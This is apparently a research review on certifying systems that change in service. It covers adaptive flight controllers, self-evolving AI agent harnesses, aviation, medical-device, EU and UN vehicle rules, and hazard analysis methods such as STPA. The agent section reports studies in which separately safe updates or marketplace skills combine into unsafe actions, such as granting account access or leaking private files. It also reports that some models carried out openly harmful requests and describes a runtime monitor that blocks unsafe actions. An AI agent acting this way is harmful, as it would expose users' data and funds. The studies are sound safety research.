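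Advocates of adaptive systems often cite a DC-10 that lost its hydraulics near Sioux City, leaving the crew to steer with engine thrust, and a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder swung fully to one side. Rushby replies that improving the aeroplane is the better remedy in both cases. He also doubts that anyone could state useful assumptions about damage for an authority to assess. His argument for improving the aeroplane is a good one for those two accidents, but it does not help with damage that no designer has foreseen.

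The balance depends on rates that nobody knows well. Suppose that damage beyond the reach of a conventional controller occurs once in 10⁸ flight hours, and that an adaptive controller would save half of those aircraft. It would prevent 5 × 10⁻⁹ losses per hour. If it operates all the time, it does more good than harm only if it causes losses at a lower rate than that. By the rule from the previous section, showing this from experience alone would take about

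3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million

hours without such a loss. Restricting the adaptive controller to damaged aircraft would reduce the risk to healthy ones, but something would have to decide when to switch. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and thinks that pilots would never use a manual one.

Engineers still pursue adaptive control. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the agency chose an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15's. Rushby sees a better case for adaptation in routine flights by undamaged aircraft. A conventional controller may need as many as 30 sets of gains, each of which needs certification. An adaptive controller could replace many of these sets if a simpler, certified controller were ready to take over.

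## How often do individually safe updates combine unsafely in AI agents?

Some AI agents already change themselves while in use. An agent consists of a language model and an agent harness, which is the memory, prompts, skills and tools around the model. Memory stores facts and lessons from earlier tasks, prompts give standing instructions, skills are reusable procedures, and tools let the agent act, for example by making a payment. A self-evolving agent rewrites parts of its harness based on experience, usually without changing the model. As with learning flight controllers, two agents that start out identical may later behave differently.

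Developers often accept such changes one at a time. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an agent studies its own failures and proposes several small edits to its harness. The system tests each edit separately against the current harness, on one set of tasks whose records the agent has studied and another whose records it never sees. It then merges every edit that raises the success rate on at least one set and lowers it on neither. With three models and three benchmarks, every final harness completed more tasks than the initial one, so the merged edits seem to have worked together well enough to improve task completion. But the tests measured task success rather than safety, and they tried each edit without the others.

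This resembles incremental certification, because the developer relies on separate approvals instead of assessing the whole updated agent before adopting it. The main difference is that the agent lacks the isolation that partitioning provides on a shared aircraft computer. The model reads its instructions, retrieved memories and tool descriptions together, and any of them may change how it uses the others. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, notes that stable interfaces make local checks easier, but that changed outputs or shared state can spread faults beyond the edited component. The risk of an update also depends on its form. According to another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the same content may be harmless in a single conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once it becomes part of a workflow rule or a skill.

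Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that changes to an agent's control logic or model can influence more decisions than changes to its stored notes, and are harder to trace or reverse.

### A test with four configurations

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often updates that are acceptable separately become unsafe together. In its example, a rule lets an authorised group use any bank account the agent knows about. One update changes a prompt to add Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to memory. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

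The researchers used published methods to generate updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools, none of them designed to cause harm, and put them into a common harness around one model, Qwen3-32B. For each user request and each chosen pair of updates to different types of component, they ran the agent in four configurations.

| Configuration | First update | Second update | Condition for including the case |
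|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | No | No | The agent behaves safely |
| 10 | Yes | No | The agent behaves safely and still does the task |
| 01 | No | Yes | The agent behaves safely and still does the task |
| 11 | Yes | Yes | None, as this is the result under test |

A case is eligible only if it meets all three conditions. An eligible case counts as a failure if the agent behaves unsafely in configuration 11 and the record of its actions shows that the violation arose only with both updates active. This excludes updates that were dangerous on their own.

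| Benchmark | Cases tried | Eligible | Failures | Failures as a share of eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

These failures correspond to Rushby's second route, an overlooked interaction. The share of eligible cases that fail is the right measure for judging piecewise approval, because separate checks would have rejected the other updates. But it exaggerates the differences between the benchmarks. As a share of all cases tried, the failures are 3.7, 1.1 and 1.4 per cent.

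The 600 AgentDojo cases also cover only ten pairs of updates and one task, calculating a refund. The researchers paired one tool update with each of nine prompt updates and one memory update, and tried each pair on 60 variants of the task. One bad pair could therefore account for all 22 failures. On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if the cases are independent.

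Agent Security Bench has the broadest sample, with 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent, including financial, legal and medical ones. But for each kind's tool update, the researchers deliberately chose a tool that could have serious consequences, such as one that shuts down systems. A harness that gained only harmless tools would presumably fail less often.

Some of the unsafe combinations may also be due to chance, since a language model may respond differently to the same request on different runs. An agent that behaved unsafely on 1.5 per cent of runs, whatever its updates, would still be unsafe on the fourth run in 1.5 per cent of cases where the first three were safe. That is about the rate on Agent Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agent's actions partly to rule out such coincidences, but they do not report repeating the runs, which would have been a more direct check.

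The experiment is good evidence that approving updates separately can miss unsafe combinations, even when nobody is attacking the agent. It gives little idea of how common such combinations are in ordinary use, and the researchers say they did not set out to estimate this for any deployed system.

### Three updates at a time

Testing every pair of updates would also miss some unsafe combinations. Zhang and colleagues tested sets of three updates, counting a case as eligible only if the results were acceptable with no updates, with each update alone, and with each pair. All three updates together then produced unsafe behaviour in 15 of 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo (10.9 per cent) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5 per cent). Agent-SafetyBench yielded only nine eligible cases out of 637, too few to analyse.

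The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Call each stored version of a memory, prompt, skill or tool a state, and group the states into three types: memory (*M*), prompts and skills (*P*), and tools (*T*). If a combination contains at most one state of each type, and states of at least two types, the number of combinations is

*n*ₘ*n*ₚ + *n*ₘ*n*ₜ + *n*ₚ*n*ₜ + *n*ₘ*n*ₚ*n*ₜ,

where each *n* is the number of states of that type. With 20 of each, this comes to

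3 × 20² + 20³ = 1,200 + 8,000 = 9,200.

Now suppose the agent adds one memory. It can combine with any of the 20 prompts and skills or none of them, and with any of the 20 tools or none, but not with none of either. That makes

(1 + 20) × (1 + 20) − 1 = 440

new combinations to check. With 40 states of each type, the total is 68,800, and each new state adds 1,680.

Even these figures are too low for many agents, which may retrieve several memories at once. If any selection of the 60 states can be active together, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations. Developers would also have to test each combination on many requests, because an interaction can have no effect until a request uses all the states involved.

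A low failure rate per pair is therefore not very reassuring. Suppose each pair has an independent 1.53 per cent chance of being unsafe, as the Agent Security Bench result might suggest. A harness with only four states of each type has 48 pairs across types, and the chance that at least one is unsafe is

1 − 0.9847⁴⁸ ≈ 0.52.

This illustrates how small risks accumulate. It is not a forecast, because the measured rate applies to a pair of updates on a particular request, and pairs that share an update are probably not independent.

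### Checking only the combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to avoid checking everything. They record possible interactions in a hypergraph, whose links can join any number of points instead of only two as in an ordinary graph. A single link can therefore represent an interaction that needs three updates at once.

Each state of the harness is a point in a hypergraph. When the agent adds a state, the software looks at recorded interactions near it and proposes new interactions that include the added state. A smaller language model discards those that seem implausible. A monitor tracks which states are active in the agent's current decision. Once all the states in a recorded interaction are active, the monitor checks the agent's proposed action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

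The researchers compared this method with three others on the same eligible cases. SHE retests the whole harness after each update, and HarnessLens retests only the behaviour that a change is likely to affect.

| Method | Failures left on AgentDojo (of 157) | On Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | On Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
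| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the hypergraph monitor, the remaining failure rate was at most 1.27 per cent on any benchmark. The monitor checked 20.1 to 33.6 per cent of candidate actions, depending on the benchmark, and added about 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds. Retesting the whole harness did worse than both methods because a test reveals only the interactions that its tasks happen to activate.

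The monitor judged actions by the same safety criteria that the researchers used to count failures, so the experiment shows only that the hypergraph usually triggers a check at the right moment. In real use, someone would first have to define what counts as unsafe, as with monitors for physical systems. The monitor also misses any interaction that isn't in the hypergraph, much as a change impact analysis follows only recorded links.

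It is also unclear how much the monitor interferes with useful work, because Zhang and colleagues give no completion rate for agents without any safety mechanism. Monitored agents completed 54.5 to 63.3 per cent of tasks, slightly more than agents under most of the other methods.

### A proof with three elements

The experiments might leave the impression that better checks on each update could solve the problem. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a short proof that they cannot in general. Write cl(*A*) for the set *A* of an agent's capabilities together with everything they make possible. Call *A* safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing forbidden. Now take three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which only *f* is forbidden, and a single rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then

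cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe,

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe, but

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

For example, *u*₁ could be reading private files, *u*₂ sending data over the internet, and *f* leaking private data. The union of two safe sets can thus be unsafe.

The failure requires a rule with more than one input. If every rule had a single input, one of the original sets could already produce anything the merged set could. A rule with three inputs gives the three-way failures described above, because any two of its inputs are safe without the third.

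Spera presents this as the first such formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities, but acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians had seen it in Horn clauses (rules of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*"), and computer scientists had seen it in Petri nets, which model processes that run at the same time. For decades, security researchers have studied how people can combine permissions to gain powers that no single permission grants. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a follow-up paper, proves that checking safety in this framework is equivalent to evaluating a program in a simple form of Datalog, an established logical language, and concludes that the framework needs no new theory of computation.

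Spera also has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper lists his affiliation as the company Minerva CQ and discloses a provisional patent on the methods it describes. This interest does not affect the three-element proof, which anyone can check, but it is a reason for caution about how widely the methods apply.

In the model, removing a capability can never make a safe set unsafe. That is reasonable for permissions, but wrong for a real system in which one of the capabilities is a safety check. The model also assumes that somebody has listed *f* as forbidden and knows the rule that produces it.

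The proof also does not show how often such failures occur. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. But such steps are usually harmless. In Spera's example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight.

### Skills from a public marketplace

Published skills offer a way to look for risky combinations outside constructed experiments. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. They used software to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, and defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over a network. By these rules, 869 skills were already unsafe alone. The remaining 651 form

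651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575

pairs, of which 47,075, or 22.25 per cent, had a forbidden combination between them.

The researchers treat that figure as an upper bound. Their software matched patterns in text, so it could label a skill as handling passwords and keys because the skill's description said "no API keys needed". They therefore audited 200 of the flagged hits, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each hit, and one person, who could see their verdicts, made the final decision. Weighted by how common each combination was, 18.2 per cent of the hits were confirmed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.3 to 27.4 per cent.

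The 18.2 per cent is a share of hits, and one pair can produce several hits, so the share of flagged pairs that are risky may differ. If each pair's hits are either all real risks or all false alarms, about 4 per cent of the 211,575 pairs are risky. The 18.2 per cent figure depends heavily on a few judgements. File reading with network access made up 43 per cent of all hits, and the auditor upheld 2 of the 20 sampled. Upholding one more would have raised the figure by about two percentage points.

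A stricter definition of risk gives a much lower count. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) also required that the agent be able to see one skill's output and pass it to the next. Among 1,062 popular ClawHub skills, matching risk labels alone produced 829,462 associations, but only 13 chains of skills met the stricter conditions. That is roughly one chain per 43,000 pairs of skills, compared with Wang and colleagues' estimate of about one risky pair in 25. The two studies used different samples and methods, and the stricter search may have missed some chains. Even so, the gap is so large that a single percentage means little unless the definition of risk is given with it.

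Whether a skill counts as "individually safe" also depends on the check used. Li and colleagues found 612 risky chains in a larger set of 13,598 skills that the marketplace had labelled clean. A separate commercial scanner rated every skill safe in only 84 of those chains (13.7 per cent) and flagged at least one skill in nearly all the others. Better checks on single skills might therefore catch some of the risk, though a warning about one skill does not identify the dangerous chain.

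Whether an available combination of skills leads to harm also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same openly harmful request and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. In a separate test with tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the whole harmful task in all nine trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued commands for part of the task in eight trials and refused in the other.

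This control is compatible with the harness experiment because the two tested different kinds of requests. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary requests and found that harmless-looking updates could lead the agent to act unsafely, while the control measured whether models obey harmful requests. But if models differ this much in whether they obey such requests, failure rates for Qwen3-32B may not apply to other models. A developer who replaces the model would have to test the combinations of updates again, even if nothing else in the harness had changed.

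## What may change after approval under current rules?

The developers in the previous section chose their own tests for updates, but for aircraft, medical devices, machines and cars, the law determines which changes need new approval. Authorities usually approve either a frozen version or a bounded set of changes that the manufacturer may make later.

| Product | What may change without a new approval | Who decides whether a change qualifies |
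|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Behaviour within the approved design, but not the design itself | The authority, or an approved design organisation for minor changes |
| Medical devices in the US | Changes covered by a plan that the regulator has authorised, and minor changes | The manufacturer |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Changes planned in the original assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | The provider |
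| Machinery in the EU | Planned changes, and others that do not call for significant new protective measures | Whoever makes the change |
| Road vehicles under UN rules | Software that does not affect the approved characteristics | The manufacturer, using an audited process |

### Aircraft

European law classifies changes to an approved aircraft design as major or minor. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability. A company that EASA has approved as a design organisation can approve minor changes itself, so a change can be approved without an official looking at it.

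For machine learning, EASA published Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that can act automatically while a person oversees them (Level 2). The paper is guidance, not law. EASA applies it to early projects through special conditions, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer.

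Issue 02 applies only to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. In an annex, EASA adds that it will not accept applications with continual learning "at this stage". This is easy to confuse with two training methods that the paper also discusses. In unsupervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error. Either kind of training can finish before approval and produce a frozen model. (EASA blurs the terms itself, because the same annex uses "self-learning" to mean unsupervised learning.)

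EASA also limits the use of frozen models. It will initially accept models trained on labelled data only below its two highest assurance levels, which manufacturers normally need where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It will accept models trained by unsupervised learning only at a low level.

A system with a frozen model can still change what it does in flight. In the more advanced form of Level 2, the pilot and the system can redistribute tasks in real time. The approved "allocation scheme" fixes the full set of tasks the system may perform, such as moving the flaps and setting the thrust. In cruise, the system might manage only speed, while in the initial climb it might also control the flaps and thrust. If either the pilot or the system can perform each of ten tasks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide them. The scheme limits the possible divisions, but an assessor still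 has to consider them and the handovers between them.

If a manufacturer changes an approved model, EASA expects a change impact analysis to determine which assurance work to repeat. For example, a firm that retrains a runway-recognition model on images from snowy airports would have to check the new data and probably retest the model in the old conditions as well as in snow. Moving the unchanged model to another processor also requires an analysis. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over, because differences between computing environments can subtly alter a model's results.

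A model's surroundings can change even if the model is frozen. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to keep checking, while the system is in service, whether the assumptions behind the training data still hold, including whether the system's own operation has invalidated them. For example, a model that recommends routes could shift traffic until the patterns it learned from no longer exist, which could cause an interaction failure.

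### Aviation rules still in preparation

EASA has begun to write binding rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, again for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention learning in service. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

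In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA's announcement does not list continual learning among the additions, so it gives no sign that the position in Issue 02 has changed.

Industry and regulators are also developing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for machine learning, says authorities are expected to recognise the standard as a way to comply with the future rules. Under the standard, engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. A model that learned in service would change after that verification.

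The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the group writing the standard, lists ED-324 as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. None of the eight titles on the group's list mentions continual learning.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps learning in service. Unmanned Airspace reports that manufacturers can assure a learned system during design and then monitor it in service. For a learning system, the FAA says that assurance must become part of the operating environment or of the learning process. The essay *Static vs. Dynamic* quotes the agency as saying that such systems "may necessitate new regulations", for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA's reason, quoted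 in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is that a learning system may adapt in a way that weakens its original safety profile.

The FAA's first approvals are for models that are not updated after deployment, although the roadmap does not ban learning systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function of low criticality and gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance. This approach lets the FAA learn from real cases before it writes general rules. However, an agreement about a static network that only gives advice offers little guidance on how to approve a learning controller.

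### A plan for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance divides a plan into three parts.

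A hypothetical program monitors intensive-care patients and warns staff when one is deteriorating. It detects 90 per cent of deteriorations and gives eight false alarms per bed each day.

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer states what it intends to change. Here, it will retrain the model on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The sensors, patient types and purpose will stay the same.

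The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. For example, the manufacturer might commit to testing each version on the records of 2,000 patients whose data were not used in training. It would release a version only if that version detected at least 90 per cent of deteriorations and gave fewer false alarms than the current one. The protocol would also cover how to inform users and monitor the new version.

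In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Fewer false alarms should make staff more attentive to real ones. But the added data could make the model worse for patients who are rare in the new hospitals, so the manufacturer might test it on those groups separately.

The manufacturer can release a retrained version that detects 92 per cent of deteriorations and gives five false alarms. A version that detects 88 per cent fails, however few false alarms it gives. A version that needs an extra sensor falls outside the plan, so the manufacturer has to consider whether to apply again.

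Without the fixed limit of 90 per cent, small losses could add up over many updates, as the delays did in the brake example. The 2022 law guards against a related kind of drift. Many US devices reach the market by comparison with an existing device, and the law requires the comparison to use the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan.

In the guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how the planned modifications affect one another and the rest of the device, and what their combined effect is. This is stricter than approving each harness update separately, because the manufacturer has to consider combinations before the FDA authorises the plan. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so a device could in principle keep learning in service. Such a device would resemble Diemert and Weber's Type III, in which the system tests its own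 new versions, and the case for its safety would depend heavily on those tests.

### Planned changes in European product law

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which the provider sometimes carries out itself, and must pass another after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

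The Act expressly provides for the kind of learning that EASA rejects. The two positions are compatible because most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft. The Act requires future aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, and NPA 2025-07 responds to that section. The rule on predetermined changes is in Section 5, which this requirement does not cover.

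As adopted in 2024, the Act applies the high-risk rules to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has more concrete rules for machines that change themselves. Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" evolves as intended. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Even while the machine is learning, neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation.

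A robot may learn a faster way to stack boxes inside its cell, but it may not learn to work outside the cell or relax the speed limit that protects people. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting a person, an independent body must take part in the assessment. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so people may dispute whether the term covers models that stop learning before sale.

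For other changes, the Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification: a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so a factory that installs a new program on a robot arm has to judge whether it has legally become the arm's manufacturer.

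### Updates to cars

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the EU but not the United States, which does not use this system of type approval. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects any approved system. If the update would change characteristics covered by an approval, the manufacturer has to obtain an extension or a new approval. Other updates, such as a new map display, can go ahead without either.

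Each approved system can carry a software identification number that inspectors can use to check whether a car has the approved version. As with flight controllers that learn, the number would not show what a car had learned after leaving the factory.

The manufacturer must also identify how an updated system depends on others in the car and whether the update affects anything else needed for safe operation. The brake controller update in the earlier example would need this change impact analysis. The authority can audit the process, but it mostly relies on the manufacturer to notice that the slower brakes affect the emergency braking.

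UN Regulation No. 157 adds requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive without constant supervision in limited conditions. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports from cars in service. These reports could reveal interactions that nobody had predicted.

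### Interactions between approved products

All these regimes address interactions to some extent, mainly within a single product. An aviation authority considers the whole aircraft, and the UN rule on updates covers the whole car. EU machinery law treats machines that work together under common control as a single machine, so whoever assembles them must assess the combination. Manufacturers must also ensure that connecting another device does not lead to a hazardous situation. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Where relevant, providers must also analyse interactions with other AI systems as part of their monitoring after sale.

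European air traffic rules assign this work more precisely. As EASA explains in the Concept Paper, an organisation that directs aircraft must assess the safety of changes to its equipment, procedures and staffing taken together. An organisation that supplies it with a service, such as navigation signals, only has to show that the service will behave as specified. This division is sensible because the supplier may not know how its customers use the signals, but it works only if someone makes the wider assessment.

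There may be nobody with that job when two separately approved products both change. Suppose the patient monitor sends its warnings to another company's paging system, and nurses must receive each warning within 30 seconds of the first signs of trouble. The monitor takes *a* seconds and the paging system takes *b* seconds, and both take 10 at first. Each company's approved plan allows updates as long as its own product's delay stays at or below 20 seconds.

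| Monitor updated? | Paging system updated? | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 + 10 = 20 seconds |
| Yes | No | 20 + 10 = 30 seconds |
| No | Yes | 10 + 20 = 30 seconds |
| Yes | Yes | 20 + 20 = 40 seconds |

Both companies have kept to their plans, and either update alone would have been acceptable. The plans limit *a* and *b* separately, but safety depends on *a* + *b*. On a graph, the permitted delays form a square with sides of 20 and an area of 400. The line *a* + *b* = 30 cuts off a triangle with an area of 50, so an eighth of the permitted combinations are unsafe.

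The companies could prevent this by limiting each delay to 15 seconds. But they would lose some freedom to update their products, and someone would first have to know about both products and the 30-second requirement. The hospital is in the best position to know, but it does not apply for either approval.

Regulators can still approve some parts for use with other companies' products. Since 2018, the FDA has created categories for glucose sensors, insulin pumps and dosing software designed to work with one another. The pump's manufacturer must, among other things, ensure that treatment remains safe if the connection to the dosing software fails. The approach is practical because the parts exchange a small amount of well-understood information and each category has defined requirements. Automated cars from different manufacturers have no such arrangement, and they can affect each other on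 the road without exchanging any data.

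## Which hazard analyses can find interaction hazards before operation?

Assessing a combination of products, such as the patient monitor and the paging system, requires finding hazards that neither supplier has listed. Traditional methods look for parts that might break, so they are less useful for hazards that arise when nothing breaks. Researchers have therefore developed methods that examine commands, simulate whole systems or test settings in combination.

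### Starting from failures

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide a system into components, list the ways each could fail, and work out the consequences for the whole system. Many engineers also score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) scored failures of a car's collision avoidance system this way in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. A software defect that stops the driver from taking over the brakes scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as a sensor was rated equally severe but scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues warn that such numbers can mislead.

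Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with an unwanted event and ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and join the answers with "and" or "or". Suppose emergency braking fails if the radar fails, or if both of two brake circuits fail. If the radar fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and each circuit independently with probability 10⁻⁴, the total is about

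10⁻⁵ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) = 1.001 × 10⁻⁵,

so nearly all the risk comes from the radar. The tree handles combinations of failures, whereas an FMEA considers them one at a time.

FMEA and fault tree analysis both lead engineers to look for failures inside components. In the road test of seven cruise-controlled cars, the last car slowed so much that its controller disengaged. No component had to fail for this to happen, so an FMEA of each car would have had no entry for it. Engineers can add such an event to a fault tree, and some versions of FMEA cover software that produces wrong outputs. But engineers have to think of the interaction first, and neither method helps them much with that.

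Combining several failure-based methods does not solve this problem. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2023, *Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis*) applied FMEA, fault trees and event trees to a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and communicate by radio. (An event tree traces how an unwanted event could develop, depending on which safeguards work.) They argue that one technique is not enough for cooperating machines, and their simulated platoon crashed less often after the analysis. But they looked for faults, such as a wrong acceleration command from the lead vehicle, and a platoon can be string unstable even when every command is correct.

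### STPA on a car with two controllers

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which commands could put the system in a hazardous state, whether or not anything has broken. A simplified car with automatic emergency braking can illustrate the method's four steps. When a camera signals an obstacle ahead, a brake controller applies the brakes and an engine controller cuts the power to the wheels.

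The analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is injury in a collision. One hazard, H1, is that the car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time. Another, H2, is that the car slows or loses power where other drivers do not expect it.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. They also note each controller's process model, its internal picture of the situation, which may be wrong. In this car, no signal passes between the two controllers, so the engine controller has to infer from the camera whether the brakes are on.

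In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command could be unsafe | "Apply the brakes" | "Cut engine power" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car does not brake for an obstacle (H1) | The engine keeps driving the wheels during emergency braking (H1) |
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes hard on a clear road (H2) | The car loses power while overtaking (H2) |
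| Given too early or too late | Braking starts too late to stop in time (H1) | Power stays on for the first part of the braking (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The brakes release while the car is still approaching the obstacle (H1) | Power returns before braking has finished (H1) |

In the last step, they look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command. Take the last entry in the table. Hard braking tips the car's nose down, the camera loses sight of the obstacle, and its signal stops. Under its specification, the brake controller continues until the car has stopped, but the engine controller restores power as soon as the signal ends. The engine is now working against the brakes. If the brakes alone would slow the car by 8 m/s² and the engine reduces this to 6 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s increases from

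20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to 20² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres.

The analysts can then write constraints for the designers:

- The engine controller must not drive the wheels during automatic braking.
- The brake controller must inform the engine controller when automatic braking starts and ends.
- The engine controller must not treat the loss of the camera signal as the end of braking.

The second constraint adds a message to the design, so the analysts must repeat the last two steps for that message. For example, if the message that braking has ended gets lost, the car could be left without power in moving traffic, which is H2 again.

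STPA does not estimate how likely hazards are. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) compares it with the hazard analysis prescribed for road vehicles and concludes that STPA covers more types of hazard but does not support risk analysis. An aircraft manufacturer that has to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would therefore still need a method such as fault trees.

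### Applying STPA to the adaptation loop

In a self-adaptive system, the managing system, which is the software that chooses adaptations, can also issue unsafe commands. Earlier hazard analyses for such systems mostly examined the managed system and assumed that the managing system would carry out adaptations faithfully. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber extend STPA to cover both systems.

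Adaptive systems provide a standard control structure in which the parts of the managing system that monitor, analyse, plan and execute are all controllers. Probes carry measurements to the managing system, and effectors apply its changes. The four parts share a store of knowledge about the system, its surroundings and its goals, which serves as a process model. If that knowledge is wrong or out of date, every part can work correctly and still produce an unsafe configuration.

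Analysts then classify each adaptation into one of the four types described earlier, which determines what else they must consider. Even a Type 0 adaptation, which should not affect safety functions, can affect them if a probe requests data so often that a critical program runs out of processor time. For Type I, the system might apply a configuration outside the approved set. For Type II, it might apply an approved configuration after conditions have moved outside the permitted limits. For Type III, the command to enter a fail-safe configuration might arrive too late.

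Diemert and Weber applied the method to their imaginary water heater and to published descriptions of two other systems.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe commands | Scenarios | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT, a wireless security network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
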